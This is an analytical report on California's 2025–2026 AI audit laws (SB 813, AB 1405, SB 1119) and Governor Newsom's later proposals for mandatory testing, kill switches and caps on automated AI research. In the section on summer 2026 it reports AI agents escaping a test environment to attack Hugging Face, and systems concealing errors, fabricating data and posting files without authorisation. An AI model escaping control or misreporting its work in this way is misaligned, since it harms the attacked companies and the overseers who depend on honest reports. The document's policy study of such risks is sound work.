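The only bill in the inventory aimed at frontier developers is SB 53 itself, which lost its audit clause in 2025. The inventory covers audits, so it would miss a bill that only made developers run their own tests. AB 1864 came closest to a minimum safety standard. It would require AI models to follow federal screening standards meant to guard against AI-enabled biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, but it addresses only that danger.

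The list fits the ceiling view's prediction of few frontier mandates and a turn to other AI topics. However, at least three of the four audit clauses disappeared in 2025, before SB 53 became law. These clauses covered chatbots as well as frontier models. Legislators were therefore already dropping audit duties from AI bills for reasons other than SB 53.

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The committee inferred that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of any system for deciding who may audit and by what standards. If so, California would have to set up that system before it could require audits.

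The trade groups' later conduct gives some reason to doubt this. When legislators proposed such a system, TechNet opposed it, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records that the Business Software Alliance told the Senate that year it was concerned by any legislation creating audit regimes for private-sector AI. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Alliance also opposed the final bills, arguing that California would be setting up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. The industry thus used the lack of standards to argue both against requiring audits and against having California organise them.

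### SB 813: from legal protection to voluntary assessment

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, began as a liability bill. In the version of 26 March 2025, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had civil immunity for harm the models caused, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By 1 May, McNerney had replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

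To be designated, a certifying body would have needed a plan for keeping the risks of the models it certified at an acceptable level. The plan would have had to address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The body could also have withdrawn a certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements. These details come from the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The incentive for developers to submit to outside scrutiny was that a certificate would help them in court.

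McNerney removed the incentive on 5 January 2026, four days after SB 53 took effect. His new version proposed a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would designate independent verification organizations to assess AI risks. A group called Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee approved this version 5 to 2 on 22 January, and the full Senate later passed the bill 31 to 7.

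In June McNerney partnered with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1405. His commission would write voluntary safety standards and her registry would track the auditors, according to his office's release, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, which EIN Presswire also carried. His office compared the standards to LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings.

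The June text would have had the seven-member commission write two kinds of standard: minimum compliance standards for whether an AI system met California law, and advanced safety standards for whether it went substantially further. The advanced standards would have had to include criteria on whether the system's risk was appropriate to its purpose, its likely misuses and the severity of possible harm. Auditors qualified to apply them would have been called independent verification organizations. Developers could have ignored the advanced standards, but no other California bill on the committee's list would have had a state body write general safety standards for AI models.

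On 1 July the Assembly committee made several changes. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, wanted the legislature to help appoint commissioners, so McNerney let the Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one member each. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people couldn't have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the usual state procedure for making regulations, with public comment and judicial review. TechNet objected to a California-only definition of a system that "substantially exceeds" what the law requires, because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes.

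By the end of August, McNerney had removed the commission and both kinds of standard. Under the final version, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, selects verification organizations. These changes removed the features that the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had attacked, although the Business Software Alliance still objected. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate agreed 37 to 0 the same day. Some later reports described the discarded version. Gizmodo, for instance, wrote that SB 813 establishes the commission, but the signed law doesn't.

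### AB 1405: a register of auditors

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. Wiener was a coauthor (LegiPlex, *California Assembly Bill AB1405 Compare Versions*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as preparation in case the law later required AI audits. At that time, the bill covered only independent third-party audits required by state statute, and the committee noted that no statute required them.

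The bill passed two Senate policy committees, by 11 votes to 1 and 11 to 2, but then stalled over its cost. The Government Operations Agency estimated that running the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That committee placed the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for expensive measures, and it was still there in July 2026. Neither the cost estimate nor the delay was related to SB 53.

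Bauer-Kahan changed the bill considerably before it passed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which tracks the bill's wording, shows that the register's opening date moved from 2027 to 2029. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon after signing the report.

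However, the law's scope widened to cover any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, whether or not a statute requires the audit. The register will therefore have a use even if California never requires frontier developers to undergo audits.

### What Newsom signed on 9 September

SB 813 defines an independent verification organization as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The auditor may be a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the application requirements and selection criteria, and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires each applicant to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks,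 metrics and methods it proposes to use.

The agency will judge the assessors and their methods, but SB 813 gives it no role in judging the models. A state commission would have written the standards under the June version, but the final law lets each assessor propose its own methods and has the agency decide whether the assessor is good enough. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature.

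SB 813 requires an organization to be operationally and managerially independent of the company it assesses, and that company may not control its conclusions. The company may pay the organization at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. A developer can still choose its assessor and hire a different one next time, a weakness SB 813 shares with financial auditing.

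AB 1405 gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to create a public register of auditors, set annual fees that don't exceed the scheme's cost, and give the public a way to report misconduct. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. Applicants must name the California laws they audit against, list their professional certifications, and describe their procedures and the standards they apply. The law doesn't require an entrance exam. Auditors must use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

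The independence rules in AB 1405 are more detailed than those in SB 813:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, although ordinary payment for the audit is allowed.
- It may not audit work that it designed, built or operated for the company.
- It may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for whatever is under audit.

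Licensed accountants can meet these rules by following their profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the state board that licenses them. If someone reports a registered auditor for misconduct, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The law protects employees of auditing firms who report violations, but it sets no fines of its own.

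Every covered audit must end in a signed report giving its scope, results and limitations. If the company's internal safety standards fall within that scope, the report must also cover whether the company followed them. The report goes to the audited company, and neither law requires the company to publish it or send it to the state. Verification organizations must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no earlier than 12 months after designation. Those reports cover the organizations' methods, funding and governance, but don't have to include findings about the models assessed.

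No developer has to undergo an assessment under either law. SB 813 expressly doesn't require a company to engage a verification organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading. McNerney called the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's statement on the signing. He also described SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country, but the law firm WilmerHale, in a review published by Mondaq (2026), counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia.

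If a large frontier developer hires a firm in 2029 to check whether the developer is following its SB 53 framework, this is probably a covered audit, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow that framework. The firm would then have to be on the register. A developer with a weak framework could still pass the audit by keeping every promise in it.

If the developer instead asks a verification organization whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, AB 1405 may not apply, because the assessment concerns the model's danger rather than legal compliance. The developer could also hire no one without breaking either law, although SB 53 would still require it to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments.

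SB 813 gives developers little reason to volunteer for an assessment. The 2025 version offered assessed developers a substantial legal benefit, a presumption of reasonable care, but the legislature dropped it in 2026 without requiring assessments instead. Under the much weaker provision that remains, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system by a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant to the case but not conclusive. A good assessment may also help a company win customers or prepare for a future mandate.

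### The companies' change of position

Anthropic already supported outside testing in March 2024. It predicted then that some form of third-party testing would become a legal requirement for widely deployed models, but said the right standards were not yet clear. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee. He wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency" and compared frontier models to aircraft. He proposed that a qualified third party be required to test models above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

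Anthropic published a more detailed proposal alongside the essay. It would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. The evaluators would publish a review saying whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims, and would be free to criticise its conduct. California's new laws require neither this access nor a published review, but Anthropic still supported SB 813 and AB 1405, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq (2026).

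OpenAI's position changed more than Anthropic's, since it had opposed SB 53 a year earlier. In spring 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that combined duties like SB 53's with annual audits. In late August, about ten days before California's session ended, it asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also quoted an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the company's motive. A request that late had little chance of becoming a bill that year.

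OpenAI announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, the day Newsom signed them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would support state laws that strengthen AI safety until Congress acted. He also backed SB 1119 and AB 1864. According to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements because it was concerned that AI could speed up its own development, and some of its agents had recently gone rogue. Lehane argued that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development called for "more than voluntary commitments", but SB 813, one of the California bills he endorsed, created a purely voluntary scheme.

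This support came too late to explain why the legislature passed the audit bills. Neither company appears on the Assembly committee's list of registered supporters on 1 July, and OpenAI announced its position ten days after the final votes on SB 813. Newsom may have found the bills easier to sign with both companies behind them. But endorsing a voluntary audit scheme commits a company to very little. OpenAI's support for compulsory audits in Illinois is much better evidence that it had changed its mind.

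### Compulsory audits for companion chatbots

On 10 September, the day after he signed the two audit laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child-safety audits and assess risks every year. They must also have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and notify parents when a child turns off safety settings or, in certain cases, threatens self-harm. According to the summary on Mondaq, it is the first law in the country to require independent child-safety audits.

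Well before the law passed, the July version of SB 1119 already required operators to undergo an annual audit of their compliance and had the attorney general set professional standards for auditors by regulation. The attorney general could share specified parts of the audit reports with other agencies and prosecutors. Unlike SB 813, SB 1119 therefore requires companies to be audited against duties written by the legislature. According to the WilmerHale review, it also lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, sue over violations.

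Legislators tried to require chatbot audits in 2025, but they cut the audit clauses from SB 243 and AB 1064, and Newsom vetoed what remained of AB 1064. A year later he signed a chatbot law that requires audits, so by then he had no general objection to making AI companies pay for outside checks. OpenAI had no such objection either, and strongly supported SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August (OpenAI, 2026).

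The legislature made chatbot audits compulsory without waiting for a mature auditing profession. The state register of auditors was still more than two years away, and the committee had treated the lack of recognised auditors as the main obstacle to audit mandates in general. AB 1405 also provides that it won't delay an audit required by another law that takes effect before its own provisions do. Frontier audits are harder, because an auditor must judge dangers that have rarely or never materialised, while a child-safety auditor can check for parental controls and suicide-prevention procedures. That difference could justify starting with chatbots, but it doesn't explain why nobody seems to have proposed a frontier audit duty with a later starting date, like the one in the July 2025 version of SB 53.

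Legislators also passed mandatory rules for other uses of AI. Newsom signed SB 867, a four-year ban on selling toys with built-in chatbots for children under 16, and SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislature was evidently still willing to restrict AI companies and had the votes to do so, but it acted mostly where the people at risk were easy to identify, such as children and employees.

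### How SB 53 featured in the debate

On the ceiling view, opponents of new bills would cite SB 53 as a reason to wait. The Assembly committee quoted objections from the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet at some length, but that argument isn't among them. TechNet instead warned that SB 813 might conflict with the audits under negotiation in the chatbot bills, which it described as requirements for "frontier AI models". However, the bills before the committee proposed only voluntary measures, so opponents had less need to argue that SB 53 was enough. A bill that required testing would have shown more clearly whether they would make that argument.

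WilmerHale reports that Newsom vetoed three AI and privacy bills at the end of the session over concerns about their breadth and workability. None was a frontier audit or testing bill, so the vetoes also don't show that SB 53 set a limit on further frontier regulation, and Newsom never had to say whether he thought it was sufficient.

To show what California lacked, the committee described how SB 53 had lost its audit clause and compared the law with Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature had passed and the governor was expected to sign. The Illinois bill largely mirrors SB 53 but adds annual third-party compliance audits, with access to the necessary materials and a published summary of the findings. The committee also pointed to a draft bill in Congress that would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verification organization twice a year. It thought California's lack of an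 audit requirement was becoming more significant as other governments and the industry came to support independent evaluation.

The base view predicted this kind of argument, but the argument led only to a voluntary scheme. SB 813 and AB 1405 were not written as extensions of SB 53 either. Both were introduced before Newsom signed it, neither amends it, and neither uses its definitions of a frontier model or a large frontier developer. Their digests mention SB 53 as existing law, and McNerney said SB 813 carried out the call by Newsom's working group for third-party assessment. SB 813 makes that assessment easier to arrange but doesn't require it.

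The session is best understood as groundwork for frontier audits, while its mandates covered other uses of AI. Mandatory testing made less progress, since neither audit law sets a test that a frontier model must pass. A later bill could build on the groundwork by requiring frontier developers to hire a registered auditor or a designated verification organization. SB 813 states that it doesn't impose this duty, but that wouldn't stop another law from imposing it.

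The legislature also has time to pass that bill. California must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 2028 and open its register of auditors by 2029, and Newsom later ordered officials to carry out both laws faster. In 2027 or 2028, the legislature could restore the audit clause it cut from SB 53 and still keep the original 2030 start date.

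## Why did Governor Newsom call for mandates in late 2026 after vetoing them in 2024?

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two voluntary audit laws, Governor Newsom ordered state officials to recommend how California could make outside checks on frontier developers compulsory. The report he released two months later proposed mandatory safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models. Several of these ideas had been in SB 1047. The most likely reasons he changed course are that AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked real companies, and that the heads of leading AI companies were by then asking for outside scrutiny. At the start of December 2026, none of the proposals was law.

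### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. They got onto the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines*.

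The attack did not immediately lead to a state mandate. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (27 July 2026) complained that people were mostly treating it as a mistake to learn from that required no new rules. The exception was in Congress, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had just introduced the Frontier Act. The commentary considered the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but doubted that Congress would pass it intact.

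California's legislature still had about five weeks left in its session, and it used them to pass SB 813, but only after McNerney had removed the state safety commission and its standards. The lack of a testing law suggests that the Hugging Face attack was not enough by itself to change the state's policy. It doesn't show that legislators were indifferent, since they had very little time to write such a complicated law.

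In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on social media that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that his former colleagues quickly agreed. When Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, McNerney was already linking his bill to that week's warnings, which he said had shown that the most powerful systems posed "real threats to humanity" (McNerney's office).

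That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in the development of frontier models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to The Indian Express' *California Governor issues executive order on AI safety*. Its systems had concealed errors, fabricated data and put files on the public internet without authorisation. Newsom signed his order two days later.

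These incidents also exposed a gap in SB 53. If an escaped model attacks a company but injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, the developer generally has to report the attack only if the model deceived the developer in the way the law describes. CalMatters noted that advocates of stricter rules wanted a lower threshold that would cover more such incidents. Newsom could therefore point to a specific fault in his own law that the public could easily understand.

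### The order of 18 September

Newsom's order gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, with advice from outside experts. It also told agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405. It did not itself require any company to do anything, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* pointed out. TheWrap listed the measures that officials were to consider:

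- placing an independent verification organization inside each frontier company's laboratories to conduct regular audits and evaluations
- having such an organization verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that state law already requires
- requiring a "kill switch", meaning a way to shut down a frontier model in an emergency, and having a verification organization check regularly that it works
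- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, with the Hugging Face attack as the example.

The proposals on verification and incident reports built on SB 53. The audit clause that SB 53 lost in 2025 would only have tested whether a developer followed its own protocol. The proposed outside check would have gone somewhat further, covering whether the developer's framework was adequate and honestly applied. The developer would still have written that framework, and the order did not yet call for the state to set safety standards.

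The kill switch came from SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. Wiener praised Newsom for the order and told CalMatters he was glad that "the strong AI safety framework I laid out in 2024" was still guiding policy. Wiener had said in February that audits might return under the next governor, but Newsom revived the idea before leaving office.

### What had changed since the veto

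When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he accepted the need for safety protocols and did not object to audits or a shutdown requirement in themselves. He criticised how the bill chose which models to cover, and feared that restricting large developers risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". The question is why he came to see the danger as greater, or regulation as less harmful to innovation.

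The incidents explain most of the change in Newsom's view of the danger. In 2024, SB 1047's supporters warned that an AI system could escape its developer's control, and opponents could dismiss this as speculation. By September 2026 it had happened repeatedly, and the attacks had victims. Christopher Cabaldon, a Democrat from Napa who chairs the state Senate's privacy and technology committee, told CalMatters that "there is no doubt the conversation has changed." In 2024, he said, nobody could mention the risks of AI without adding "something about curing cancer."

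A mandate became easier for Newsom to support after the companies changed their position. Several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed SB 1047, but by the time of the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would give outside evaluators the same access to their systems as employees. Newsom had good reason to care what the companies thought because the AI boom was driving San Francisco's economy and bringing the state billions of dollars in tax revenue. A rule that requires what two leading companies have already promised to do is much less likely to drive them away.

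Expert advice had changed far less. Newsom's own working group called third-party assessment essential in June 2025, but SB 53, which he signed that September, did not require it. He acted on the group's advice more than a year after receiving it.

Newsom also had political reasons to act. His term ends in January 2027, so he won't have to run the system he proposes, and he is a likely candidate for president in 2028. President Donald Trump wanted faster AI development and dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", which gave Newsom a clear way to distinguish himself. He released the November report in Washington and asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

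Newsom's ambition probably explains some of the publicity around the report, but it explains the timing poorly. His national ambitions and his quarrel with Trump both predated September. The order came less than a week after Amodei's call for a slowdown and two days after OpenAI's disclosures.

Newsom reopened SB 53 less than a year after signing it, which also weakens part of the ceiling view. On that view, he would be reluctant to reopen the law because he would have to admit that its balance was wrong. He made no such admission and presented the new measures as an extension of his own success. His office titled its summary of the November report *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

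### The November report

The Government Operations Agency prepared the 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford University, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. It is dated 16 November, the governor's deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it on 18 November.

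The report deals only with catastrophic risk. CalMatters reported that it leaves out automated discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its coauthors argued, however, that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test models for other harms.

The report's most important proposal is that the state should set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones. Under SB 53, each developer decides what level of safety is sufficient and must then follow through on its commitments. Under the report's plan, licensed verification organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and apply them throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would have enough access to the models to do this and would give regulators their unredacted findings.

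This would be a full testing mandate, since outsiders would test the models against a standard the developer had not set. It would also go well beyond the voluntary scheme in SB 813.

Accounts differ on whom the standards would cover. The governor's office says "all AI companies must follow" them, while UA.News reports that they would apply only to major developers of advanced models. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Standards for every AI company would address that complaint but burden many start-ups. If the standards applied only to major developers, Newsom would be accepting the feature of SB 1047 he had criticised most.

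The state would license the verification organizations and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or lacked the necessary technical skill. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning evaluators to companies, so that developers no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them (CalMatters). If the state made the assignments, an auditor that criticized a company would be less likely to lose future work. The state would then have to judge which evaluators were competent to test each model.

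A surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors would fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 created but did not fund. If audits were voluntary, the surcharge would discourage them by making them more expensive. If they were compulsory, a company could not avoid the surcharge by skipping the audit.

The table compares the report's main proposals with SB 53 and SB 1047.

| Proposal in November 2026 | Kind of change | Earlier provision |
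|---|---|---|
| State baseline standards for safety, security and transparency | New | SB 1047 relied on reasonable care; SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Return to SB 1047, in a stronger form | SB 1047 required developers to test before release and undergo a yearly outside audit |
| State licences for verifiers, and possibly state assignment of them | New | SB 813 has the state select verifiers, but developers decide whether to hire one |
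| Critical incident reports within 48 hours, covering more kinds of incident | Amendment of SB 53 | 15 days under SB 53; 72 hours under SB 1047 |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | Amendment of SB 53 and, for contractors, a return to SB 1047 | SB 53 protects employees who work on critical-incident risk |
| Proof that a developer can shut down its models | Return to SB 1047 | SB 1047 required a full shutdown capability; SB 53 does not |
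| Emergency shutdown orders by state officials | New | Under SB 1047 the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction |
| Disclosure of the computing power used to automate AI development | New | Neither bill required it |
| State power to limit the use of AI to design AI | New | Neither bill had it |
| Surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute | New source of money for an old plan | Both bills planned CalCompute but left its funding to the legislature |
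| Rule on who pays for harm | None in the governor's summary or CalMatters' list | SB 1047 let the attorney general seek damages; SB 53 has no rule on compensation |

The proposals therefore draw on both bills and add several powers that Wiener did not include in either. The main part of SB 1047 they leave out is liability. State attorney general Rob Bonta addressed liability in court by suing OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks the week the report was released.

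Wider whistleblower protection would also support the testing proposals. Outside evaluators often work as contractors, whom SB 53 does not protect. If the state gives them access to a company's most capable models, they may learn about dangers the company would prefer to hide, and they will need protection to report those dangers.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. A developer that has to report within 48 hours may not yet know what went wrong, so its first report may be incomplete or mistaken. But agents that escape onto the internet can do a lot of damage in 15 days.

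### How an emergency shutdown order would work

The kill switch combines two proposals, one requiring developers to show that they can shut down their models and the other allowing state officials to order a shutdown.

To issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. These details come from an Anadolu Agency report relayed by UA.News.

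Bahrad Sokhansanj, a senior research scholar at the Institute for Law and AI, told CalMatters that the state needs legal authority to act if, for example, a model is attacking a power plant. If such an attack put lives in immediate danger, SB 53 would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but it gives no official the power to stop the model. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but only by showing that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties. Under the November proposal, officials could order an immediate halt even if the developer had done nothing wrong, and a court would review the order afterwards.

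If cutting the model off from the internet were enough to stop the attack, the rule requiring the least restrictive measure would presumably prevent officials from shutting down the service for every customer. That protection matters because a mistaken order could disrupt thousands of businesses before a judge reviewed it.

Accounts differ on when officials could use the power. CalMatters describes it as applying when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, also includes cases where the company is unable to. If the company is unable to, an order might achieve little unless officials could also direct someone else, such as the data centre running the model. A developer also cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded onto their own machines.

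### Limits on automated AI research

The November report also addresses recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Some experts believe that using AI to design AI makes the resulting systems more dangerous. They fear that each generation of models would speed up work on the next until people could no longer follow or control the process.

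The report's proposals would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would let the state cap that use. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law and AI, called this a ban on recursive self-improvement, Newsroom America reported. The governor's summary describes only a power to set a cap, which would restrict nobody until officials used it.

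The cap would be difficult to set. An AI system that helps an engineer correct code is clearly different from one that designs and trains a new model by itself, but there are many stages in between, and officials would probably have to decide how much human direction is enough. The disclosures would at least show them how fast each company was automating its research before they imposed a limit.

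This proposal had no counterpart in SB 1047, which regulated the dangers of a model and not the use of AI to build the next one. It is also the part of the report closest to the slowdown that Amodei and other company leaders had called for, because it could affect how fast companies develop AI. Most of the other proposals would affect how carefully they develop it.

### Objections from Hilton and the industry

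Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor, was the most prominent critic of the September order. He told CalMatters that AI risks would be a "very urgent priority" for him and that he was very interested in requiring outside safety monitoring. A day later, after Newsom had issued the order, Hilton rejected the kill switch as "a gimmick" and did not endorse outside monitoring. He didn't want to rush into "really bad regulation" during a panic. He did support convening an expert panel and said he would convene one too.

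Hilton also doubted that the companies meant their warnings. He argued that if their leaders really thought they were about to end the human race, they would stop at once instead of raising money to do more of the same work. But a developer may believe that AI is dangerous and also expect a less careful rival to take its place if it stops alone, which is why some of these leaders wanted everyone to slow down together. The agents' attacks also happened regardless of what the executives believe.

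His complaint about haste is stronger, because officials had only two months to design standards, a licensing system, shutdown powers and limits on AI research. Newsom had said when he announced the order that the stakes were "too high to wait or delay action" and promised to act thoughtfully. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, thought the subject should be the next governor's top priority. Sokhansanj gave a more specific reason for urgency, saying that the state's existing emergency tools were designed for malware and the cybersecurity problems of 10 or 15 years ago.

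Industry supporters warned that excessive regulation could harm a business California wants to keep. Trade groups had earlier objected to SB 813 and AB 1405, arguing that one commission could not master every field and that the auditing profession barely existed. Those objections apply more strongly to a mandatory scheme.

The November report partly addresses these objections. Because it covers only catastrophic risk, the state would not need standards for health care, finance and every other use of AI. Specialist organizations would turn the standards into tests, and licensing would exclude unqualified auditors. But there may still be too few qualified people to test every frontier model throughout its development. The legislature would also have to accept compulsory state safety standards, after removing voluntary ones from SB 813 in August.

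Anthropic's chief global affairs officer told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation, and would keep working with California's leaders. He did not commit Anthropic to supporting the shutdown power or the limits on automated research.

Safety groups were more enthusiastic. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, urged Newsom and the legislature to put the recommendations into law at once. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on third-party audits, asked the governor to call a special session or act under his existing powers. Both statements appear in Newsroom America, which drew on releases from Newsom's office, which may be why it quotes only favourable reactions.

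### The bills and the next governor

Legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, but two senators had already announced their plans. State senator Josh Becker's press release dates from 20 October, according to the link in KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* reported that his Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish how much they invest in it, and undergo independent verification. Becker asked whether people would board an aeroplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

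CalMatters describes a Becker proposal, apparently the same one, as a "pacing" bill. A research quota could slow development because staff and computing power assigned to safety could not be used to make models more capable. But it would not guarantee a safer model, since a company could meet the quota with research that achieved little. The law would also need to define safety research clearly, because some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, makes the model safer in some ways and also easier to sell. State standards like those the November report proposes would set requirements for the model itself, so they could work alongside a quota.

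McNerney proposed a bill that would establish AI safety standards and require safety evaluations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The bill would go further than the voluntary standards he had dropped from SB 813.

Legislators had shown some interest in acting before the report came out. In late October they questioned AI executives and experts at a hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Wiener won't write the California bill because voters elected him to Congress in November, but he promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

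Wiener had also joined the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois AI safety laws in asking the companies for an agreement that third parties would verify. His office said the companies could do this immediately, while governments caught up, and that it would not replace legislation.

The next governor, the Democrat Xavier Becerra, was much more specific after he won the election than he had been during the campaign. In September his spokesman promised "firm guardrails around real harms" and active enforcement of existing law. Asked whether Becerra supported compulsory kill switches and outside monitoring, the spokesman said only that Becerra would close gaps and strengthen standards as the technology evolved. Becerra led Hilton by 22 percentage points in a poll that week, so he had little to gain from taking a detailed position. The California Chamber of Commerce and the California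 Labor Federation had both endorsed him, and Encode, another of SB 53's sponsors, had donated to his campaign.

Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on". He wanted to work fast with legislators on laws that would set strong standards, require independent checks and full incident reporting, and let the state shut models down (CalMatters). He added that companies should not grade their own safety and would earn trust through "verification, not pinky promises". This committed him to most of the report's central ideas, but he did not mention a cap on automated AI research and left open how strict the standards should be.

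Newsom wanted to move faster. On 17 September, the day before his order, he raised the possibility of a special legislative session. Saxena reported that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. The new legislature, whose members took office on 7 December, would have had only about two weeks to pass it.

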